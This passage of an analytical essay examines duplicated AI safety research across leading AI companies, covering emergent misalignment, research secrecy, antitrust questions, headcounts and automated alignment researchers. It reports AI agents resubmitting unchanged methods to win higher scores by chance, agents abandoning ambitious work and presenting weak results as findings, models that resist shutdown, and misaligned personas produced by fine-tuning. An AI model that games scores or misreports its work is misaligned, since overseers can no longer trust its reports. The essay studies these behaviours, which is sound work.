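Three-quarters of the cause remains. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why two teams can both steer a model successfully with directions that only partly overlap. Nobody can measure the angle between OpenAI's latent and the direction from the open models, and the same is true of latents from different companies' dictionaries.

OpenAI's results also suggest that a single direction is too simple a description of emergent misalignment. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a public summary, says that "a misaligned persona feature" controls the effect, but the paper it summarizes identified ten latents. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a sarcasm latent could cause. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly as expected from any single latent.

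The companies' explanations differ most on the cause. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes an unpleasant character more active. The reasoning of the misaligned versions of o3-mini supports this proposal, since it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A direction calculated from good and bad answers isn't by itself evidence about characters, because it might represent harmfulness or a tone of voice.

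*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that earlier training put in place. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but they warn that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But OpenAI produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues produced it in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Those models had much less good behaviour to lose, so erosion may contribute but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

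Two papers from 2026 come closer to a direct comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats the shared direction, the overlapping changes to models' weights and OpenAI's persona latents as different views of one "persona object". It claims to extract that object before any misaligned model exists, which would be better evidence of a cause than a direction taken from an already misaligned model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) more cautiously notes that similar directions don't establish whether the same model components produce the misalignment, and that shared components may still have different functions.

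For now, the explanations match on how to control the behaviour, but their accounts of why it happens are similar only in wording. Researchers could settle much of this by applying all three methods to one open model, measuring the angles between the resulting directions, and checking whether removing one direction disables the others.

### What a joint plan would have saved

Some of the work in June 2025 was redundant. OpenAI, Turner's team and another group that included Betley and Evans each created a dataset of harmful medical or health advice and showed that it caused broad misalignment. A second dataset was useful in case the first had some quirk, but a third added little. OpenAI also tested advice in eight fields, and the results were so similar that three or four would probably have been enough. Several teams developed their own methods for finding a direction for misalignment but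 didn't compare them on the same model.

Other parts of the research had no substitute. Outsiders can pay to fine-tune GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could examine its activations, and only Anthropic could test what happens when a model cheats in its own training process. The small models were also essential, because they let university researchers and AISI look for faults cheaply.

A coordinated group could have agreed at the start on one set of questions, two unrelated judges and a few shared datasets. One team could have tested open models of many sizes with several seeds while OpenAI studied GPT-4o, and another could have compared the internal explanations on a single open model. This would probably have produced the same confidence with somewhat fewer people. The reduction would have been modest, though, since *Persona Vectors*, the OpenAI paper and the first of the two papers on open models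 list 19 authors between them, many of whom presumably had other projects.

The bigger gain would have been getting the result sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein's study appeared 15 months after the discovery, although researchers could have tested new questions, seeds and model sizes almost immediately. Several teams were studying the problem by then, but more of them worked on new datasets and explanations than on systematically checking the original rate.

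A joint plan would also have had risks. If every team had used the same datasets and looked for the same things, perhaps nobody would have compared answer lengths or pursued the erosion hypothesis. No plan could have included the discovery itself, because it surprised the people who made it. The most sensible arrangement would have been to let teams choose their own explanations and training data, but have each team run one common test as well.

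## Safety research kept inside companies, and attempts to share it

In every case so far, at least one team had published its work, so others could check it. Schreiber and Goldstein could test emergent misalignment on new questions because the original team had released its own questions. If two companies do the same research and both keep it to themselves, the second project takes as much work as any other repetition but confirms nothing, because nobody can compare the results.

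The earlier example with made-up numbers shows what companies lose by not sharing results. If two companies test the same safety technique with unrelated measures and both get positive results, each can put the probability that it works at 0.87 if they share them, but only at 0.72 if they don't. If the second company instead gets a negative result and doesn't share it, the first continues with a technique it would otherwise have dropped.

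Partial secrecy can mislead outsiders too. Suppose three companies test a claim in this way and publish only positive results. Even if the claim is false, at least one of them will get a positive result 69 percent of the time. A reader who learns only that at least one of the three got a positive result should put the probability that the claim is true at 0.59, but a reader who doesn't know about the other tests will put it at 0.72.

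### What employees report

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, is the main collection of evidence on secrecy and lists duplicated work among its harms. Its author looked for statements about publication policies and questioned current and former employees. After this research, the author was confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

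Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work "isn't published". Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on TopK autoencoders, said that the company published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both may be right, because French-Owen had mostly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. Gao also warned that he might be better than the average employee at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled resistance on a few projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that, over the years, approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

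The essay's author asked two Anthropic researchers about publishing safety research, one in late 2023 and the other more recently. The first said the company's policy was to publish it even if this hurt the company commercially, but that not all of it was published. The second said researchers were "generally very free to publish" but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

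The essay summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

A six-month embargo can do a lot of damage in a fast-moving field. Google DeepMind published its gated autoencoder in April 2024. If the company had held the paper back for six months, it would have come out too late for Anthropic's June comparison of new designs, and Google DeepMind's own JumpReLU would already have replaced it.

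This evidence is thin. It comes from only a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and most spoke about one company. The embargo applied to all generative AI papers, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those concerned safety. None of the accounts describes a company repeating a competitor's hidden result, so we can't use them to estimate how much work secrecy wastes. The essay suggests tracking how many safety papers each company publishes compared with its other papers, which would at least show whether companies are becoming more secretive about safety than about other research.

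### Why companies keep research back

Much of the unpublished safety work probably stays internal for ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure to release a model may use a new safeguard without describing it publicly. Engineers may also think a series of small improvements isn't worth a paper, even if reading about them would save another company months of work. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most unpublished safety work to reasons like these.

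The commercial motives the essay lists are more speculative. A company might want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or want to be ready for stricter laws before its competitors. It might also withhold a technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would make people ask why the company hadn't adopted it. The essay has better evidence from self-driving cars, citing interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that people in that industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee said that cars around the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over".

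A commenter on the essay argued that companies gain little commercially by hoarding research that reduces only the risk of catastrophe. Customers benefit directly from a reliable model, but a catastrophe would affect everyone, whichever supplier they had chosen, so few would pay extra for a slightly smaller chance of one. The essay's author replied that unreliability and catastrophic risk are hard to separate. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and is also a sign of something worse. The commenter accepted the example. If the commenter's general point holds, companies would be most secretive about practical safeguards and least secretive about research on catastrophic risks, which roughly fits what French-Owen and Gao said about OpenAI.

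Some secrecy is legitimate. Publishing a working jailbreak for a model already in use would help attackers. Some safety research also makes models more capable. One commenter gave the example of scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks that people find hard to judge. Another concern is that future models will be trained on the papers. Alex Turner has argued that a model may learn to misbehave from texts that describe AIs misbehaving, though he doubts that researchers could prevent this by censoring themselves.

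Some reasons for keeping safety research private don't justify withholding it from a competitor's safety team. When a company discovers a jailbreak, a competitor's model may have the same weakness, so a private warning would be useful and fairly safe. Research that makes models more capable is harder to share, because the competitor is the one most likely to exploit it.

### Whether secrecy creates more safety teams

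Secrecy may have a benefit. If a careful company shares all its safety research, a careless one can copy the results and spend its own money on more powerful models. Holding some research back may force other companies to build their own safety teams. According to the essay, those teams might understand the methods better and use resources that would otherwise go towards making models more capable.

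This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's case for research inside the firm, but it only works if something like regulation or demanding customers forces the careless company to act. Otherwise, the company could do without the safeguard. Each company still needs a team when methods are published, because it has to test them on its own models. Researchers who rebuild a competitor's secret method would probably learn nearly as much by rebuilding a published one, and they could then check their answer against the publication.

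### Publishing failures and short notes

Companies can share results without merging their teams or agreeing on a plan. Publishing short notes, including notes about failures, takes the least work. Suppose a failed project took 60 working days and a full paper about it would take another ten. Publishing the paper saves work overall if there is more than a one in six chance that it would stop another team from repeating the project. If a two-day note would work as well, the threshold falls to one in thirty. However, the company that writes the note does all the work and its competitors get most of the benefit, so companies will tend to publish too few.

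Some companies do share negative or minor results. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* contain many findings that would never have made a full paper. A note about a failure may put others off an idea that deserved another try, such as Anthropic's tanh penalty, so it is more useful if it explains how hard the team tried.

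Governments could also make companies publish safety research. The essay's author thinks this might be very hard to enforce, because companies could do less safety research or relabel it as capabilities research. The boundary between the two is blurred. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, as a safety technique, and it then helped make chatbots profitable.

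### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Companies need a private channel for sharing findings that are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to provide one. In March 2025 all four signed an agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The capabilities of concern include acting autonomously.

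According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement appears to cover dangers but not remedies. A company that discovers that models can evade a common kind of monitoring should presumably warn the others, but if it then invents a better monitor, it can keep that to itself. The agreement might therefore save competitors the work of finding a problem but leave each of them to solve it separately, which often takes more resources than finding it.

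The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. The essay originally urged readers to support the Forum. A commenter asked how many full-time staff it had, how large its budget was and what its workshops had achieved. The author conceded that the recommendation had gone too far without independent evidence that the Forum was effective.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

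In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against some jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but got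 more answers wrong.

Running a competitor's tests on a model is a good way to get an independent measure. A company that has used the same tests throughout a model's development may have fixed only the faults they detect, and a competitor's tests may reveal others. But a test written for one company's models can give misleading results on another's, as AISI found with Anthropic's grading rules, so the scores are hard to compare.

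The exercise was also limited to testing released models. Neither company examined the activations inside the other's models, so neither could trace the internal causes of misbehavior. They also did not share their unpublished research, so the tests could show that a safeguard had failed but not that two teams were building the same replacement.

In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would probably be more useful than testing after release, since a company can fix a model more easily before anyone depends on it. It would also require more trust, because competitors would see each other's products early.

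### The talks disclosed in September 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that a spokesperson said the discussions began in July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body. The Greek technology site Infocom noted that Lehane did not describe the content of the talks.

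Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and based the plan on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the new body would write common rules on how companies test a model before they release it, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors become certified.

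*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the plan by 李, adds that the body would specify how companies should carry out safety promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the underlying problem.

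These reports concern rules for finished models and for incidents. They don't mention any plan to exchange unpublished research or divide problems between the companies. Common standards could prevent some duplication, because three companies that have to pass the same test wouldn't each need to invent one, and they could compare their scores. But any fault in the test would then affect all three companies' results, as happened when several teams reused the original questions about emergent misalignment. Incident reports may be more valuable, since the other companies would learn where to look from a detailed account of how one company's safeguard failed, and each could investigate in its own way.

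### Whether sharing requires an antitrust exemption

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may discourage companies from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good. A 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare surveyed proposals for "safe harbors", which would protect companies that cooperate responsibly.

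The public argument in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Infocom, lawyers had cautioned that the authorities might treat a joint slowdown as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption, while Lehane said the three companies didn't need one to coordinate on safety. They may disagree less than it appears if Lehane meant common standards and Amodei meant limits on development.

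Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to write rules that would keep smaller competitors out. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller competitor, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

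The scope of the requested exemption is also unclear. Fladgate describes Amodei's proposed waiver as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. There is already some legal risk, since Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress.

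Sharing safety research is easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint slowdown. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A later Lawfare article treats a coordinated pause as the case where the antitrust problem is most acute. A company that publishes a failed experiment isn't making an agreement with anyone, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without a special exemption. A promise by one company to leave a research problem to another would probably be riskier, because competitors would be agreeing not to do something. Companies can therefore avoid much hidden duplication without new legislation, though perhaps not by formally dividing up the field.

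Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation by the end of the year. The exemption would cover some of the research that companies have good reason to withhold from the public. It would remove a legal excuse for secrecy, but sharing would be voluntary, so companies could still withhold this information for commercial reasons.

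### Developments by December 2026

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities needed special protection. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that there were no new laws by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI made further voluntary commitments by signing an international declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Its signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models and to follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Disclosing a model's risks does not require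 publishing research on how to reduce them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always hoped competitors would adopt the safety methods it published. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. The five principles do not include a duty to publish safety methods.

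Embedded evaluators might help uncover hidden duplication. They are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. If one organisation had evaluators inside several companies, they would be among the few people able to notice that two teams were repeating each other's unpublished work. They would probably have to keep this confidential unless the companies had agreed beforehand on what evaluators could share.

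## The researchers and projects that overlap uses up

People outside the AI companies can count the papers these companies publish, but not the work they repeat in secret. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted it best.

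### What the companies published

The largest category, with 31 papers (39 percent), was better ways of training models on human preferences. Mechanistic interpretability came second with 19 papers (24 percent). Only one paper (1 percent) was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful so they can test remedies on them. No papers covered multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting, or control, which tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned.

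Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but they count 19 in all. The 17 probably comes from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of faulty code. If so, Anthropic wrote 12 to 14 of the 19 papers (63 to 74 percent), and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote only five to seven in 31 months.

Anthropic had a large interpretability programme and the other two companies had much smaller ones, so it is misleading to say that the companies did interpretability three times over. But much of the other two companies' interpretability research was on autoencoders, the same tool Anthropic used. If the three papers on gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders are counted, they make up about half of the interpretability research those two companies published.

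Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The person who shared the study, by the think tank IAPS, on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that such counts ignore quality and miss valuable work that isn't a paper. The study's count leaves out Anthropic's short notes and Google DeepMind's progress updates, and it stops a month before the release of Gemma Scope. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies are especially likely to keep research on resisting attacks private.

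The figures are now more than two years old, and some of the gaps have closed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the closest to an update, though it is an inventory with different categories, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. It lists control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and research from all three companies on monitoring models. Model organisms have also become popular, and in 2025 all three companies had researchers working on emergent misalignment. Delaney and colleagues had expected work on model organisms to progress slowly without outside money or effort, and they were partly right, since emergent misalignment was discovered outside the companies.

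Multi-agent safety and safety by design still look neglected. Safety by design means building systems that are safe from the start, for example by proving mathematically that they will behave in certain ways. None of the 2025 titles that Arb Research lists for the three companies is clearly about either area, but the list is only a selection, so the companies may have done work that it omits.

### How many researchers there are

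The most detailed public headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety at 67 organisations. It estimates 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Each figure is what its author calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

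Several readers thought these numbers were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards since the previous edition, and suggested that the new total might also need to rise by 50 to 100 percent, to roughly 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change in method. The new model assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the figures for earlier years.

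In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a higher count for the companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at the three companies and xAI. It counted 119 at Anthropic, about three times as many as the other estimate. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, temporary fellows, and bug bounty participants. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all called the estimates too low but offered no figures of their own, so outsiders can't check the objection.

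| Source | Who it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety researchers everywhere | 604 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Those at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Those at organisations labelled "interpretability" | 122 |
| Mint | All safety-related staff at the three companies and xAI | 373 |
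| Arb Research | Teams at most AI companies that improve models' behaviour after their initial training | More than 500 "in some sense" |

The interpretability figure is the sum of ten rows in the headcount and is especially rough. It includes all 40 people listed at Anthropic, although the company has many other safety teams, and it leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The first error raises the figure and the second lowers it, so there may have been around 100 interpretability researchers in 2025, but nobody has published a careful count.

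Suppose the second and third sparse autoencoder programmes occupied 20 researchers for a year (a made-up number, since the companies haven't disclosed the real one). That would be about 3 percent of the 604 across the field, but almost a quarter of the 85 people at the three companies. The same headcount lists only 11 people at organisations labelled "multi-agent alignment", one of the most neglected areas, so moving all 20 there would nearly triple the number.

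### Whether those researchers would have moved

The argument that duplication is wasteful depends on researchers doing something more useful when they don't repeat a competitor's work. In the earlier example, a neglected project was worth 0.15 and another attempt with a shared approach was worth 0.12. Suppose a freed researcher takes up the neglected project with probability q and otherwise does nothing for safety. Freeing the researcher is then worth 0.15q, which exceeds 0.12 only if q is above 0.8. Stopping the duplicated work therefore helps only if more than four in five freed researchers would switch to the neglected project.

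In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was reducing its work on sparse autoencoders. By June, Nanda and Rajamanoharan had helped produce two papers on emergent misalignment in open models. Arb Research's list of the team's other 2025 work includes a study of why models resist being shut down and another on the difficulty of testing deception detectors. At least some of the freed time therefore seems to have gone to model organisms, one of the gaps in the 2024 count. However, these subjects all suit people skilled at examining and experimenting on language models. Arb lists no publications by the team on multi-agent safety or formal proofs, which need different skills.

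This is only one team, and it stayed together under a leader who wanted to change direction. In other companies, managers may have less influence over what researchers do. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he "very rarely" gets "to have anybody work on anything" because researchers choose for themselves. If that is accurate, Kitcher's picture of a laboratory director who moves a whole group at once does not fit OpenAI.

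Employers' incentives also affect where researchers would go if a duplicate project closed. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Interpretability does reasonably well. It impresses technical recruits, may help companies comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, and could make models easier to improve. Research on stopping models from seeking power does worse, because it may make models less able to pursue goals on their own, which is much of what customers will pay for. If OpenAI had closed its sparse autoencoder project in early 2024, it would probably have moved the staff to work with a quicker commercial return, such as training on human feedback, rather than to the least studied problem in AI safety.

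Delaney and colleagues do not expect companies to become much more interested in multi-agent safety or safety by design, and they address their findings to governments, philanthropists and academics. This seems the right audience, because about 86 percent of the researchers in the 2025 headcount worked outside the three companies, and grants have more influence on those researchers. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 21 percent a year, which would mean roughly 125 newcomers in the year after the count. Persuading some of them to start in a neglected area is probably easier than persuading an expert on sparse autoencoders to leave interpretability.

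The waste argument is therefore weak as a complaint about people who were already on these teams, but stronger as advice to funders and to researchers who haven't yet chosen a speciality, because they can still choose other work.

### Automated researchers

AI systems have begun to do some of the work that the discussion above assumes people do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

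Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The score on each test was

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on any one test got zero overall. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 on three tests combine to 0.25.

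For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for correcting seven of the faults, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's winning method was the best of about 150 that the program had scored. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will typically be about five points too high.

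The evidence that the methods worked is better. On a test that Claude had never seen, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The costs matter most for duplication. Chen and colleagues estimate that one automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, not counting the processors that train the models, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five copies running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. At those prices, a company that repeats a competitor's search for a training method gives up very little.

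Automation could also reduce the work each company needs to do to apply a method to its own closed models. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

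### Research without a score

Chen and colleagues' tasks came with tests that could rank the answers automatically, but much safety research has no such tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on a model for tabular data, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

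The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, dropped the ambitious ones after small and badly designed tests, and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for at least 36 hours and stopped after five. Both agents used less than half their model budget, although the system's built-in AI reviewer never recommended accepting their papers.

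Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have released most of the material for others to judge. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, so the result may soon be out of date.

Together, the two studies suggest that automation will first reduce the work of reimplementation, since agents can already handle tasks like reproducing a published method with a clear measure of success. Experienced people are still needed to decide whether the measure is any good, or which of a competitor's claims deserve checking. Their time becomes the scarce resource, and a company that uses it to supervise many routine repetitions will waste more than it did when it only duplicated some code.

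Automated replications may also fail because the agent gives up too early. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. An agent checking a sparse autoencoder paper this way might do one poorly tuned run and report that the method doesn't replicate. Google DeepMind needed more persistence than these agents showed to get Anthropic's ghost grads working.

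### Whether copies of one model can check each other

A company that can run a hundred replications overnight may still need a second team, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95 percent of those for reducing power seeking used one family of techniques, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They attribute this to the dominant literature. The copies also shared a survey, a forum and a leaderboard, so the convergence can't be blamed entirely on their being the same model.

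A standard formula shows how much a shared error can cost. Suppose that n checkers make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two checkers' errors is r. Averaging their answers is then only as accurate as averaging the answers of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only nine. Nobody has measured this correlation for automated safety research, and it must depend on the kind of error. Copies that train a model with different seeds can average out random variation between runs just as well as different people could. They are much less useful for noticing that everyone has misunderstood what a test measures.

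In the Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 percent), but a model that proposes a trick might also accept it in review. In 26 of the 39 cases, an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. These repeats were misleading as replication because the aim was to keep only the best result. The hidden test and the limits on data access offered some protection that didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

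Using a competitor's model as a checker may not be enough of a remedy. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same failings appeared. This was a single run on one paper, but it suggests that models from different companies can share weaknesses in doing research, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text.

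Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to define and supervise, and that automated work on them may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer could then be wrongly confident that a new model was safe, and a hundred agreeing replications would make that false confidence worse. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

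A company can make its automated researchers less alike. Chen and colleagues did this in two runs by accepting a method only if another model judged it novel enough. The winning methods matched or beat the usual ones on the main score. In the wider audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the new method for flattery did worse. The judge rated people's ideas slightly less novel than Claude's ordinary ones, so people were not an obvious source of variety here.

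Variety has a drawback, as in Zollman's simulations of scientists who share fewer results. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five copies from reading each other's findings, the improvement on the flattery tests fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though they ran each version only once. So copies searching for a good method should probably share their findings, while those checking a claim should work separately and use different measures.

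A second company can still add something that more copies of the same model can't, because its staff may distrust the first company's tests and write their own. That benefit is lost if both companies let similar models trained on the same papers choose the tests.
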